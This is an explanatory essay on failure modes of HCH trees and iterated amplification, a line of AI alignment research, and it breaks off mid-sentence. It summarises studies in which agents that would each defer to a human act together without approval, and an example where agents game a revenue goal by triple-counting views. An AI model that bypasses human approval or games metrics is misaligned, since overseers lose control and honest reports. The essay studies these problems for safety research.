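# How trees of time-limited human consultants can fail from within

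## How a tree of time-limited people answers a question

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined system for answering questions that are too hard for one person. A person receives a question and can ask copies of themselves other questions, and those copies can consult further copies in the same way. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), Paul Christiano offered it as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, but it is of interest in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems try to do what people want. Christiano proposed training AI systems to behave roughly as HCH would, and a system that imitated it well would also reproduce its faults.

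The definition starts with a person called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had the machine to hand. So whenever Hugh asks the machine something, he is in effect asking another Hugh who also has a machine, and so on down. These copies of Hugh form a tree. Each copy answering a question is a node, the node that receives the original question is the root, and a question that one node passes down to another is a subquestion. In a comment beneath Christiano's post, Rafael Harth points out that HCH is a family of systems that differ in which person is copied and how long each copy gets to think. Harth also notes that, under the definition, whoever asks a subquestion is paused until the answer comes back, so waiting uses up none of their time.

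Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked where the consulting stops. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, every copy of him does the same, and nobody does any work. Kennaway proposed a rule that each person ask only questions that are smaller, in some well-ordered sense, than the one they hold. Without such a guarantee, as Christiano conceded in the same discussion, the definition fits a whole class of systems, which may include a bad one. The bluntest solution is to set a fixed number of levels, so that the people at the bottom must answer without consulting anyone.

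### One question, three levels

A commenter called Vaniver illustrated the process with a mathematical proof. The person at the root sees that three lemmas would complete the proof and asks for each one. A copy working on one of those lemmas then asks for three smaller ones.

The consultant at the root is asked to show that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30 for every whole number n. Since 30 is 2 × 3 × 5, it is enough to show that the expression is always a multiple of 2, of 3 and of 5, so the consultant passes these down as three subquestions.

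- Node A reads only "Is n⁵ − n always even?" and needs no help. Both n⁵ and n are odd or both are even, so the difference is even.
- Node B reads the same question about 3, and factors the expression into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) × (n² + 1). The first three factors are consecutive numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 3.
- Node C has the question about 5 and notices that only the remainder of n on division by 5 matters. Remainders 0 and 1 are trivial. C passes down the other three: is 2⁵ − 2 a multiple of 5? Is 3⁵ − 3? Is 4⁵ − 4?

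The third-level nodes compute 30, 240 and 1,020 and reply yes. C reports yes to the root, and the root has its proof.

The person who worked out 1,020 doesn't know that the number 30 matters to anyone. The root never sees 1,020 and relies on the answer of a copy it has every reason to trust. Nodes in Vaniver's picture talk only up and down the tree, mostly at the start and end of a job, so different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it. A stuck node can report that it made no progress, and an asker can attach the history of how the question arose. Both help, though every extra line takes some of the reader's time.

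### How big the tree gets

Suppose each node asks b subquestions and the tree has d levels, counting the root as one. The number of nodes is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹ = (bᵈ − 1) / (b − 1).

With b = 3 and d = 3 that makes 13 (the proof above used only seven, because A and B needed no help). The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree could do with ten subquestions per node, ten levels and one day per person. That tree has 1,111,111,111 nodes and contains about three million years of work, nine tenths of it at the bottom level. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes could use pointers, which are references to a message that a node can pass on without copying it out. He also said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent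 in calculus. That seems the right worry, because no one in the tree has more than a day, even though the total is three million years.

A larger tree is also more likely to contain a node that goes badly wrong. Suppose each node independently has a small chance p of doing so, through a misreading or a sudden change of heart. In a tree of N nodes, the expected number of bad nodes is pN, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the ten-level tree contains about 1,100 bad nodes on average. If p is one in a billion, the chance of at least one is still roughly two in three. Anyone designing such a tree therefore needs to plan for lapses too rare for anyone to ever see in the real Hugh.

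Most such lapses would probably do no harm, since a wrong answer at the bottom has to get past nine people before it reaches the final answer. But assuming that lapses are independent makes the tree look more reliable than it is, because the nodes are all copies of one person. If a particular wording would upset Hugh, it upsets every copy that reads it in the same circumstances, so taking a majority vote among three copies doesn't help.

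### Minutes or weeks

Each node's time budget varies widely across treatments of HCH. It is fifteen minutes to a day when the concern is how much a node may safely read, several hours when the concern is a question that turns a researcher against the task, and about two weeks when the concern is messages that spread by persuasion.

A tree whose people each have fifteen minutes is hardly the same system as one whose people each have two weeks, which is 1,344 times as long. Someone with fifteen minutes cannot work through a textbook chapter and has to split the problem very finely, so nobody in the tree develops any understanding that takes days to form. Someone with two weeks can learn a fair amount, but also has time to develop elaborate errors.

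### The training scheme behind the thought experiment

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns the idea into a method for training a model, called iterated amplification. A person takes a question, asks the current model a few subquestions, and composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to predict the answers given by this team of one person and several copies of the model. To reduce the person's work, a second model learns to imitate their part. At first the model's replies are noise, so it can learn only what the person could answer unaided. The team can then handle slightly harder questions, the model learns to answer those, and the process repeats. If the model copied the team perfectly in every round, it would match a lone person after one round, a two-level tree after two, and a ten-level tree after ten.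 HCH is the limit of this process without copying errors, which is why people use it to judge the scheme.

Christiano and colleagues similarly say that, if all goes well, the trained model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. The model doesn't contain a tree, and may reach its answers in a quite different way. They tested the training on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The training worked, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

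Some failures in a system built this way would come from the copying. The model might match the person on the training questions but do something else on unfamiliar ones, or lose a little of the person's judgement at every round. These training failures would disappear if the real Hugh sat at every node. Internal failures would remain, because the arrangement requires people to work briefly on a fragment and rely on answers they have no time to check. They happen even with perfect imitations of a competent, well-meaning person, so better imitation doesn't prevent them. This report covers only internal failures.

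### Corrigible people, and groups of them

Hugh means well, but meaning well is a vague standard for a tree ten levels deep. Christiano's more careful standard is corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its user find out whether they built the right system and correct any mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them clarify what they want, and leaves them in effective control. Others often use the word more narrowly, for a machine that lets people switch it off. Wei Dai, a regular commenter on Christiano's work, summarizes Christiano's sense in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* as roughly "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". In HCH, a corrigible node honestly helps whoever asked the question, which includes helping them see their mistakes.

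Christiano hopes that corrigibility will last where other properties would wear away, because an assistant with a slightly mistaken idea of what you want will still know that you would like the mistake fixed. Small errors should therefore tend to shrink rather than grow as work passes from one assistant to the next. Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal", and gives about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that can be stated in advance and would matter for analysing AI systems.

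Even if all that is true of each node, it may not be true of the group. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's programme that he endorses as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example in which an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. Two groups of agents work on this, and nobody in either group wishes the operator ill. One group proposes getting more views as a subgoal. The other pursues that subgoal very competently, but without understanding what the views are for, and gets more views by counting each one three times.

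A sufficiently cautious node would ask what the number was for. In HCH, it can do so only by sending that question to its parent in place of an answer, and the parent, who is also running out of time, then has to see why it matters. Christiano noted the general tradeoff behind this remedy when he defined HCH. A more cautious person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. According to the FAQ, how to make a group more capable without introducing YouTube-style behaviour remains an open question.

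*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) also proves, in a much simpler setting, that a group need not defer to a human even if each of its members would. Each agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch off. All the agents receive the same payoff, which none of them knows in advance. An agent counts as corrigible if it expects to do at least as well by waiting as by either alternative. The human sometimes judges badly, and β measures how badly. An agent whose estimate of the payoff follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, that is, when it is unsure enough to benefit from the human's judgment despite the errors.

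If σ = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 2, so two agents that each expect a payoff of 1 from acting alone will both wait. Suppose that the two actions together are worth exactly 2 more than the sum of their separate payoffs. If one agent acts, the other expects to add 3 by joining in, which is over the threshold, so it acts without asking. The same is true with the agents swapped, so both acting is a stable outcome, even though each agent would have waited on its own. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility carries over to the group when the joint payoff is a plain sum, and they find failures in several cases where it is not. Their agents pass no subquestions and never persuade one another, so these results don't show that any particular tree of people would go wrong. They do mean that someone who wants a corrigible tree has to argue that the whole tree is corrigible, not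 just that Hugh has good character.

HCH could fail from within in three ways. Knowledge can be lost when a task is split up, because a person might need to see the whole task to do it and no one in the tree ever does. Steps that each look harmless can add up to a computation that works against the person who asked, as the extra views did. And a subquestion can turn the person who reads it against the task, after which their answers pass up the tree looking like anyone else's.

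## Translating a sentence that nobody reads whole

Wei Dai gave Christiano an example of a skill that may be lost when work is divided. A person has learned to translate French by seeing many French sentences paired with their English translations. They translate well but can't explain how, and the only way to draw on their knowledge is to show them a sentence. Christiano accepted that copies of this person would translate worse in a tree where no node reads a whole sentence. He added that if the pieces keep shrinking, the nodes may end up knowing no French and be able only to suggest looking things up in a dictionary.

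A short sentence is enough to see the damage:

*Marc attend sa sœur depuis une heure : elle lui a encore posé un lapin, bravo.*

Anyone fluent in French sees at once that Marc's sister hasn't turned up, that she has done this before, and that the congratulations are sarcastic. A good translation might be "Marc's been waiting an hour for his sister. She's stood him up again. Lovely." Suppose instead that four nodes each get one piece of the text.

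| Piece | A sensible translation of the piece alone | What the node is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Marc attend sa sœur* | Marc is waiting for his sister | With *depuis*, the verb means "has been waiting" |
| *depuis une heure* | for an hour | Nothing much |
| *elle lui a encore posé* | she asked him or her again | *Lui* is Marc, and there was no question |
| *un lapin, bravo* | a rabbit, well done | *Poser un lapin* means to stand someone up |

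The combined translation is "Marc is waiting for his sister for an hour: she asked him or her again a rabbit, well done." The idiom is lost because its verb and noun went to different people. The third node can't tell whether *lui* refers to a man or a woman, since French uses the same word for both. A better split would have kept *posé un lapin* together, and the third node could have asked its parent who *lui* was. The tone is harder to preserve, since *bravo* is ordinary praise that is sarcastic here only because of what the sister did.

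In HCH as Christiano first defined it, the root would just read the whole sentence, which takes five seconds. The example matters when designers limit what each node reads to protect it from harmful messages, or when the input is too long for anyone to read before their time runs out. For example, nobody can read a long novel in fifteen minutes, but a reader may need to remember page 12 to recognize that a remark on page 300 is a joke.

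### Knowledge that runs only on the whole input

Write f(x) for the right answer to an input x. To delegate the work, the root needs a rule g that turns answers about the parts into an answer about the whole:

f(x) = g(f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), …, fₖ(xₖ)).

The root had such a rule for n⁵ − n: if all three replies were yes, it answered yes. The translator has learned from many pairs of x and f(x) to produce f(x) from x, but doesn't know a g. A suitable rule may well exist, but the tree can't use it until somebody can state it.

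In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that the same may be true of working out what a request means, and even of knowing how to be helpful. People who know a language only slightly often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. A tree with only the explicit part of Hugh's knowledge would therefore take requests too literally without realising it.

A commenter called zhukeepa gave a more everyday example in the same discussion. An awkward friend goes on a date with clever replies written on slips of paper, and reads one whenever he is stuck for an answer. It is easy to tell him to leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what was wrong with them in a way that would also keep him from making similar mistakes.

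Christiano replied that such examples show how much people know implicitly, but not that an AI system must share this knowledge to be safe. He distinguishes a system that blunders while trying to help from one working against its user, and thinks losing this knowledge mostly produces blunders. He also thinks the worst blunders are easy to anticipate. For example, a system may need great sophistication to judge whether a permanently binding agreement is a good one, but very little to notice that signing it is a big step and ask first. That seems right for binding agreements, but it is less reassuring for misread requests, where the system may see nothing unusual to ask about.

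### Putting the sentence back together

Christiano also tried to find the missing rule. In his scheme, the consultant at the top holds a pointer to the list of words and considers every place where the list could be cut in two. For each cut, the consultant asks what the left and right parts might mean. For each pair of meanings, the consultant then asks what the two phrases could mean together and how plausible that is. Other consultants check whether a phrase is an idiom or search a database for similar constructions.

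This handles the sentence about Marc's sister far better than the four fixed pieces do. Some of the possible cuts isolate *posé un lapin*, and a node can find out whether those three words are an idiom by asking. But the tree gets very large. If every node asks about every cut and nobody shares results, a phrase of n words needs 3ⁿ⁻¹ nodes just to ask about its parts, or 4,782,969 for the 15-word French sentence. Christiano doesn't mind, since he expects the full tree to be impractically large and only the trained model has to be practical to run.

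Wei Dai tested the method on an English sentence about undisciplined schoolchildren who couldn't sit still, chosen because it had a second, less obvious reading. Christiano sketched how the tree would find the plain reading. He said the tree would have to go a lot deeper to find the other one, perhaps with a very large database search.

Wei Dai's broader complaint was that the people in this tree no longer use their French. They carry out a procedure from linguistics and might as well be "human transistors", so he asked why one wouldn't write a computer program instead. Christiano answered that people working on small inputs can still do much more than hand-written code. More importantly, in his view, the training scheme could turn a correct but hopelessly slow procedure into a fast one. Both points may be true, but the tree would still get its translation from a theory of language that somebody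 had to supply, rather than from the translator's skill.

That makes a gap in the theory a problem. Suppose Hugh has never heard of implicature, the linguists' term for what a speaker suggests without stating it. Neither has any copy of him, so asking again doesn't help, and they translate *bravo* as praise every time. When a customer complains, someone has to find the fault among millions of small answers. A programmer repairing translation software would look at an intermediate result and judge whether it made sense from their own feel for the language. Wei Dai pointed out that no node sees enough to do that. Another participant suggested starting from the corrected translation and asking, at each node, which subanswer would have to change. Christiano preferred to add the failure to a store of past experience that later decisions could draw on, but said he wasn't sure what the correction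 mechanism should look like.

### Borrowing the skill from outside

Christiano's main answer is to accept the loss and keep breaking tasks down, even though the tree then contains, in effect, a less capable version of Hugh who can handle only the billion or so most common questions. Such a tree has to be good at using what others know. It could still consult dictionaries, study collections of translated text, or hire a translator.

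Wei Dai raised two difficulties. First, if the small-scale nodes contribute only literal-minded labour, it is unclear why a tree should do the learning rather than ordinary machine learning. Second, hiring a translator brings back the original dilemma. If the tree shows the translator long passages, one of them may mislead or corrupt the translator, and the tree then learns from the result. If it shows only fragments, it gets the sort of answers in the table above. Christiano had already conceded that outside help involves a tradeoff between benefit and risk. He claimed only that the tradeoff becomes a separate problem from training the system.

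### Fifteen minutes with a textbook

William Saunders, who wrote a guide to Christiano's approach, asked whether you could solve a maths problem from a textbook in fifteen minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and who each have fifteen minutes with the book. In his question, time is the only limit on what people may read.

The tree would handle unfamiliar terms well, because a node can ask for a definition and then ask about any unfamiliar terms in it. Knowing which method to try would be harder, because students learn that by doing the exercises, and nobody in the tree has time to do them. If the book contains 40 theorems and the solution uses five of them in the right order, a student who has worked through the chapter might try three sequences, out of a possible 40⁵, or 102,400,000.

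A large enough tree could try every possible proof, as long as people can check each step in a few minutes without knowing the subject. Search can therefore replace skill when wrong answers are easy to recognise. Mathematics is close to the most favourable case for this. Trying a hundred million translations won't get the tone of a sentence right, because picking out the good one takes the skill that the tree was supposed to do without.

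### A cat, one pixel at a time

Christiano's most hopeful evidence came from a game he had played three times. It was inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was working on debate between AI systems. Two players argue before a judge about what a picture shows. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two edges meet at about 60 degrees. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at. Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily. He took this as fairly strong evidence that a tree could follow the same claims in reverse, from pixels up to "cat".

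The two directions take very different amounts of work. If every claim rests on five simpler ones, and six steps separate "cat" from the pixels, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 claims at the bottom. The players follow one path down and check one pixel, whereas a tree has to settle every claim. In the game, someone who can see the cat points to its ears. Nobody in the tree has seen the cat, so the nodes have to think of looking for ears and then check everywhere one might be.

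Even when players can see the picture, its features may not reliably identify what it shows. Someone who tried the game on photographs of cats and dogs found that a pale pixel might be a whisker, white fur, or light reflecting off dark fur. Pupil shape was about the only feature that worked reliably. Wei Dai objected that the method needs categories whose differences people can explain. Most of us can tell apart two acquaintances who look alike without being able to say how they differ, and in such cases the players have no claim about a feature, such as the ears, to start from.

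OpenAI tried a simpler version with handwritten digits, in which the judge sees only a few pixels that the players choose to reveal. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later version in which the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. This judge is a model trained on the players' selections, so it has learned to interpret a whole image from a few cells. That is also a skill, and the judge has all of it rather than sharing it with others. Experiments like these can show that a few well-chosen parts of an image are often enough for a judge who knows how to interpret them, but they don't test whether people who each saw one pixel could manage without such a judge.

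Recovering an answer this way also doesn't preserve the skill behind it. Someone who knows cats will recognise one that is curled up with its ears hidden, but an argument about 60-degree angles won't help identify it.

### Ramanujan's street

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for insights he couldn't explain. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu retells the story of a puzzle that a friend gave Ramanujan. A street has houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers below x have the same sum as those above it, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of this type. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

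Written out, the solution isn't long. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1,

which is a case of Pell's equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for √2, which yields the fractions 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. Taking 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408 gives n = 288 and x = 204.

Zhu agrees that a tree could use explicit steps to verify Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians have proved, but sees no reason why those steps should reproduce the intuition that led Ramanujan to the results. Christiano needs the tree to do something close to that because he hopes that HCH has ascription universality, meaning that it knows at least as much as any simpler computation it might have to judge. Wei Dai replied that if the computation is a theorem-prover that works the way Ramanujan did, the tree would presumably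 have to take it apart, find out why its methods work, and then reason in the same way. Christiano assumes that a tree can do this with k times the computation's computing resources, for some small fixed k. Wei Dai suspects that the resources the tree needs could grow much faster than the computation's, because understanding a tangled method may require a new theory.

A commenter under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought the story was exaggerated, arguing that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation in about a minute and that the link to continued fractions is standard. Another famous flash of insight, that 1,729 is the smallest number that can be written as the sum of two cubes in two ways, was already in Ramanujan's notebooks. On this view, anyone who can imitate today's best mathematicians can imitate Ramanujan.

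The correction is convincing, but it only partly helps the tree. The commenter attributes the speed to hundreds or thousands of hours spent in one area of mathematics. No node has time to put in those hours itself, but every node that is allowed to read the whole puzzle benefits if Hugh put them in before he was copied.

### Would it be any better than a large company?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, thinks that people with experience of large organisations should have expected this. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argues that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, so filling one with well-meaning copies removes less of the trouble than it seems to. In his view, organisations lack good places to divide a problem. An engineer who joined the discussion described projects where the best fix for a laser fault was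 a different algorithm, which only someone who understood both could see. Ten people could do such work by constantly explaining things to each other, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

Wei Dai, though no great believer in HCH, didn't accept the comparison. Economists' explanations of waste in organisations generally assume that people have different goals, whereas copies of Hugh share the same goals and their labour in HCH is free. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that copies can work out a sophisticated way of cooperating once and then all use it, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted Shah's point but said that anyone relying on it should make it central to the proposal and test it on people.

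Having the same aims helps, but it doesn't give people each other's knowledge. Wentworth had seen plenty of coordination trouble in firms of about twenty people who broadly wanted the same thing. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where people trusted each other completely and still spent hours each week negotiating what was safe. The negotiations ended when they began charging one another a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid, which gave them information that goodwill hadn't. Shah, who was much more hopeful than Wentworth about teams of copies, thought it would be hard to explain a solution even to a copy of himself who didn't know it.

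Another defender of HCH argued that difficulties like these make a tree slow rather than wrong. A careful Hugh could devote 99 per cent of the tree to trying different approaches and criticising the results. If nothing worked, the tree could admit its limits and offer what advice it had. Wentworth replied that extra labour can't supply some of the missing ability. If you don't know enough about a field to tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, you probably can't tell who could judge them either, and so on up the chain.

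This also makes hiring a translator less likely to help. Suppose a node with no French gets two fluent translations of the sentence about Marc, one sarcastic and one fond. It can ask another node which translator to trust, but that node has no French either. Asking the translators to explain their choices would help if the node could follow their reasons, but it's harder to follow reasons about tone of voice than to follow a proof.

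Consultants also need knowledge to admit their limits, because they first have to notice that something is wrong. Christiano agreed with Wei Dai that a small set of simple reasoning steps can't reliably detect ambiguities and errors, but he hopes that the ability will appear as the tree grows. The consultant who read *un lapin, bravo* had no problem to report, because "A rabbit, well done" is a good translation of those words.

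## Experiments in solving problems by short separate turns

The evidence so far has come from worked examples and comparisons with companies. Ought, a research organisation, set out to test directly whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces, an idea it called factored cognition. People keep dividing a task until each piece makes sense to someone who knows nothing about the rest, then hand the pieces out.

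### Ten minutes on a stranger's program

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers played a relay game that Buck Shlegeris had suggested to Ought. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code. A second player, who had not seen any of this before, then had ten minutes to continue, and so on until someone computed an answer that the website accepted.

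The players solved only four of the 40 puzzles they started, but they spent just 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, so many of the chains stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. Only 25 chains had more than five players. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and his co-author Owain Evans concluded that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay than alone, but noted that they hadn't compared the two rigorously.

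The longest chain is more informative than the average. Forty-one people spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle and made substantial progress, but a line of code that tracked which digits a number contained left out the first digit. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, because the program was too long for someone to understand it and find the fault in ten minutes.

One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. This player got the most done when a predecessor had left a specific task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer can do without knowing what the test is for. Players also began labelling their notes so that others could tell what to skip, and on one puzzle they spent several turns tidying up. Goldhaber came away thinking that whoever divides a problem should first decide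 what each piece has to return to the person who asked for it.

The consultant who asked whether n⁵ − n is always even had limited the answer to a yes or a no. The relay players had no consultant above them to ask such narrow questions or combine their results. They worked in a line, and each inherited everything that earlier players had left. In a tree, someone who suspected a bug could have asked five copies to test five parts of the program. On the other hand, every relay player could read the original puzzle, which a consultant deep in a tree often can't.

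### What the relay was evidence of

The result didn't surprise Wentworth. A participant told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. The participant said that eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. If so, some of the relay's few successes did not come from dividing the work.

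Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. For a puzzle about cubes that one person might solve in five hours, he expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 turns. He thought 45-minute puzzles were more feasible, though perhaps only because the fifth player would ignore the first four and work out the answer. He would have been significantly more optimistic if turns had lasted about 30 minutes.

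Another participant in the debate defended Ought's choice of such hard tests. He or she argued that Ought wanted tests whose success would support a case for safety, so a failure didn't show that the whole approach was hopeless. Wentworth agreed that some work divides well, as on assembly lines, but objected that using the method to align AI requires dividing nearly every problem that comes up, without any one member of the group doing a large share of the thinking. Shah's prediction shows that the relay's failure was compatible with his optimism about well-prepared copies, but doesn't support that optimism. An experiment with longer turns and practised players would have tested it better.

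### Judging one step of an argument

Ought ended the relay and in 2019 used software called Mosaic, which showed each participant one question in a tree and nothing else. Participants now judged an expert's answer in pieces instead of producing an answer in pieces. In a progress update, Ought reported that more than 60 people were working on these experiments for a total of over 150 hours a week.

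*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes one such experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether true or not, using subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations to rebut the argument. Each judge saw only one step. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given up to 200 characters each of supporting and rebutting quotations. Others judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and one failed step was enough to reject the claim.

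The final analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. When judges assessed the full arguments step by step, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, making it right 69 per cent of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 65 per cent for arguments with quotations but no subclaims, and Ought couldn't tell whether adding subclaims had helped.

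Even the 69 per cent is generous, because the researchers set the pass mark after seeing the data. Their rule failed a step if roughly the most sceptical judge put its probability below 23 per cent. Accuracy fell to 55 per cent under a different rule that used the middle judgment and a pass mark of 75 per cent. Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle.

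Some of the errors closely resembled those in the sentence about Marc's sister. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults; one of them, for instance, had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered through the text, and the second expert couldn't fit it into 200 characters. A true claim could fail in a similar way. One paragraph praised a film by describing the small humiliations its heroine suffers, and no single sentence conveyed that the film was good.

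More often, judges failed to notice a gap in the argument. One argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one version of the rule and found that overlooked gaps like this had contributed to eight.

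These judges were much more like nodes than the relay players were, since they worked separately on fragments. But two people who had read everything chose those fragments, whereas a tree given a text too long for any node to read would have to find the right quotations itself. So the errors probably understate how hard the whole task would be to do this way, although copies who had practised together might judge more consistently than these strangers did.

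### Summaries of summaries

At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, tried a whole task with a language model at most of the nodes. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes how they trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or around 1,500 words, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. So a program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk. It then summarised groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time at the first level, and continued until one summary was left. To keep the story connected, each node could also see summaries of earlier parts of the book.

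The people who trained the model wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two, looking at only one node's material. The method was attractive because they didn't need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that having people read whole books to train the model would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

Two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got those scores too, but the model's were significantly worse on average and often read like lists of events. The model's summaries also scored well below the individual steps that produced them, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text.

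In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage with the request and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Dividing the text into better chunks might have prevented this mistake. Wu and colleagues also described a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through small details across many chapters. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so whoever writes the final summary doesn't learn about the theme.

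This was a real tree several levels deep, and no node read the whole book. A careful person with the same passage might well have made the same mistake about the hand, so it isn't just a sign of a weak model. Nodes here could only summarise what they were given, whereas a consultant in HCH who received a summary with a surprising engagement could ask someone to check whether a wedding followed. Asking would help less with the slow build-up of resentment, because nothing in the chapter summaries would prompt a consultant to ask about it.

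Few people would now summarise a novel this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that can take in 128,000 tokens or more, enough for many novels and over sixty times GPT-3's limit. But models become less accurate as the text gets longer, an effect known as context rot, so there is still a reason to divide very long texts.

### A model that calls itself

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) proposed a more flexible method. They store the text outside the model, in a programming environment. The model at the root gets the question and writes code to explore the text, for example by searching for a name or printing a few pages. It can also send an excerpt and a question about it to another call of the same model, then use the reply to decide where to look next.

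With GPT-5, this method outperformed compaction, which repeatedly shortens the material to make it fit, by a median of 26 per cent on long-text benchmarks, at a comparable cost. It outperformed by 130 per cent a coding agent that could also delegate to sub-calls, so delegation alone can't explain the improvement. The method probably did better than compaction partly because the root can always go back to the original text. A summariser has to decide what to discard before it is clear what will matter, which was the problem with the details of love and resentment.

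The trees in these experiments were very shallow. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the work with two other models, notes that the original used only one level of sub-calls by default. Allowing deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and very long delays. The root can also inspect any part of the text, as Hugh can in the original version of HCH if he has time. So recursive language models are good evidence that one well-informed consultant benefits from delegating the reading, but little evidence about a ten-level tree in which most consultants have seen neither the text nor the user's question.

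### What agents don't tell each other

In many AI systems, several agents share a job, perhaps with one planning, one writing code and one testing it. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified how such systems fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they collected 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven frameworks, and distinguished 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

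*Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists the individual failures, several of which also happen among people in offices. An agent doesn't ask when its instructions are unclear, withholds a finding that another agent needs, or ignores another agent's correction. Agents also lose track of a conversation or restart it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of these failures arise only when agents share a single process, not when each has its own private context. Each node of a tree has a private context, so it has no shared conversation to lose, but it can easily leave out something that the next node needs.

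Another classification covers only failures that occur when one agent hands work to another. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, lists its four categories as data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. The consultant who didn't know who *lui* was had a data gap, and a node that knew no French but had to choose between two translators had a capability gap.

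Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would solve all this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports their argument that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail badly if their structure is flawed. This is close to Wentworth's view of bureaucracies, and they based it on records of actual failures. Still, the agents they studied were far from perfect imitations of a competent person, so better agents would presumably avoid some of these failures.

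In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) separate individual mistakes from failures of the group. They had groups of models answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own, then analysed 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer. In 94.9 per cent, the group failed to recover from an error, for instance by ignoring a correction. In 83.4 per cent, something went wrong in how the group reached agreement, such as settling on an answer too early.

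They also examined 500 discussions that ended correctly and found that these groups were better at dropping a bad idea, though they hadn't reasoned more carefully at the start. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35 per cent, but a mistaken view of the question persisted in 60 per cent of the failures and only 8 per cent of the successes.

Two further comparisons bear directly on trees of copies:

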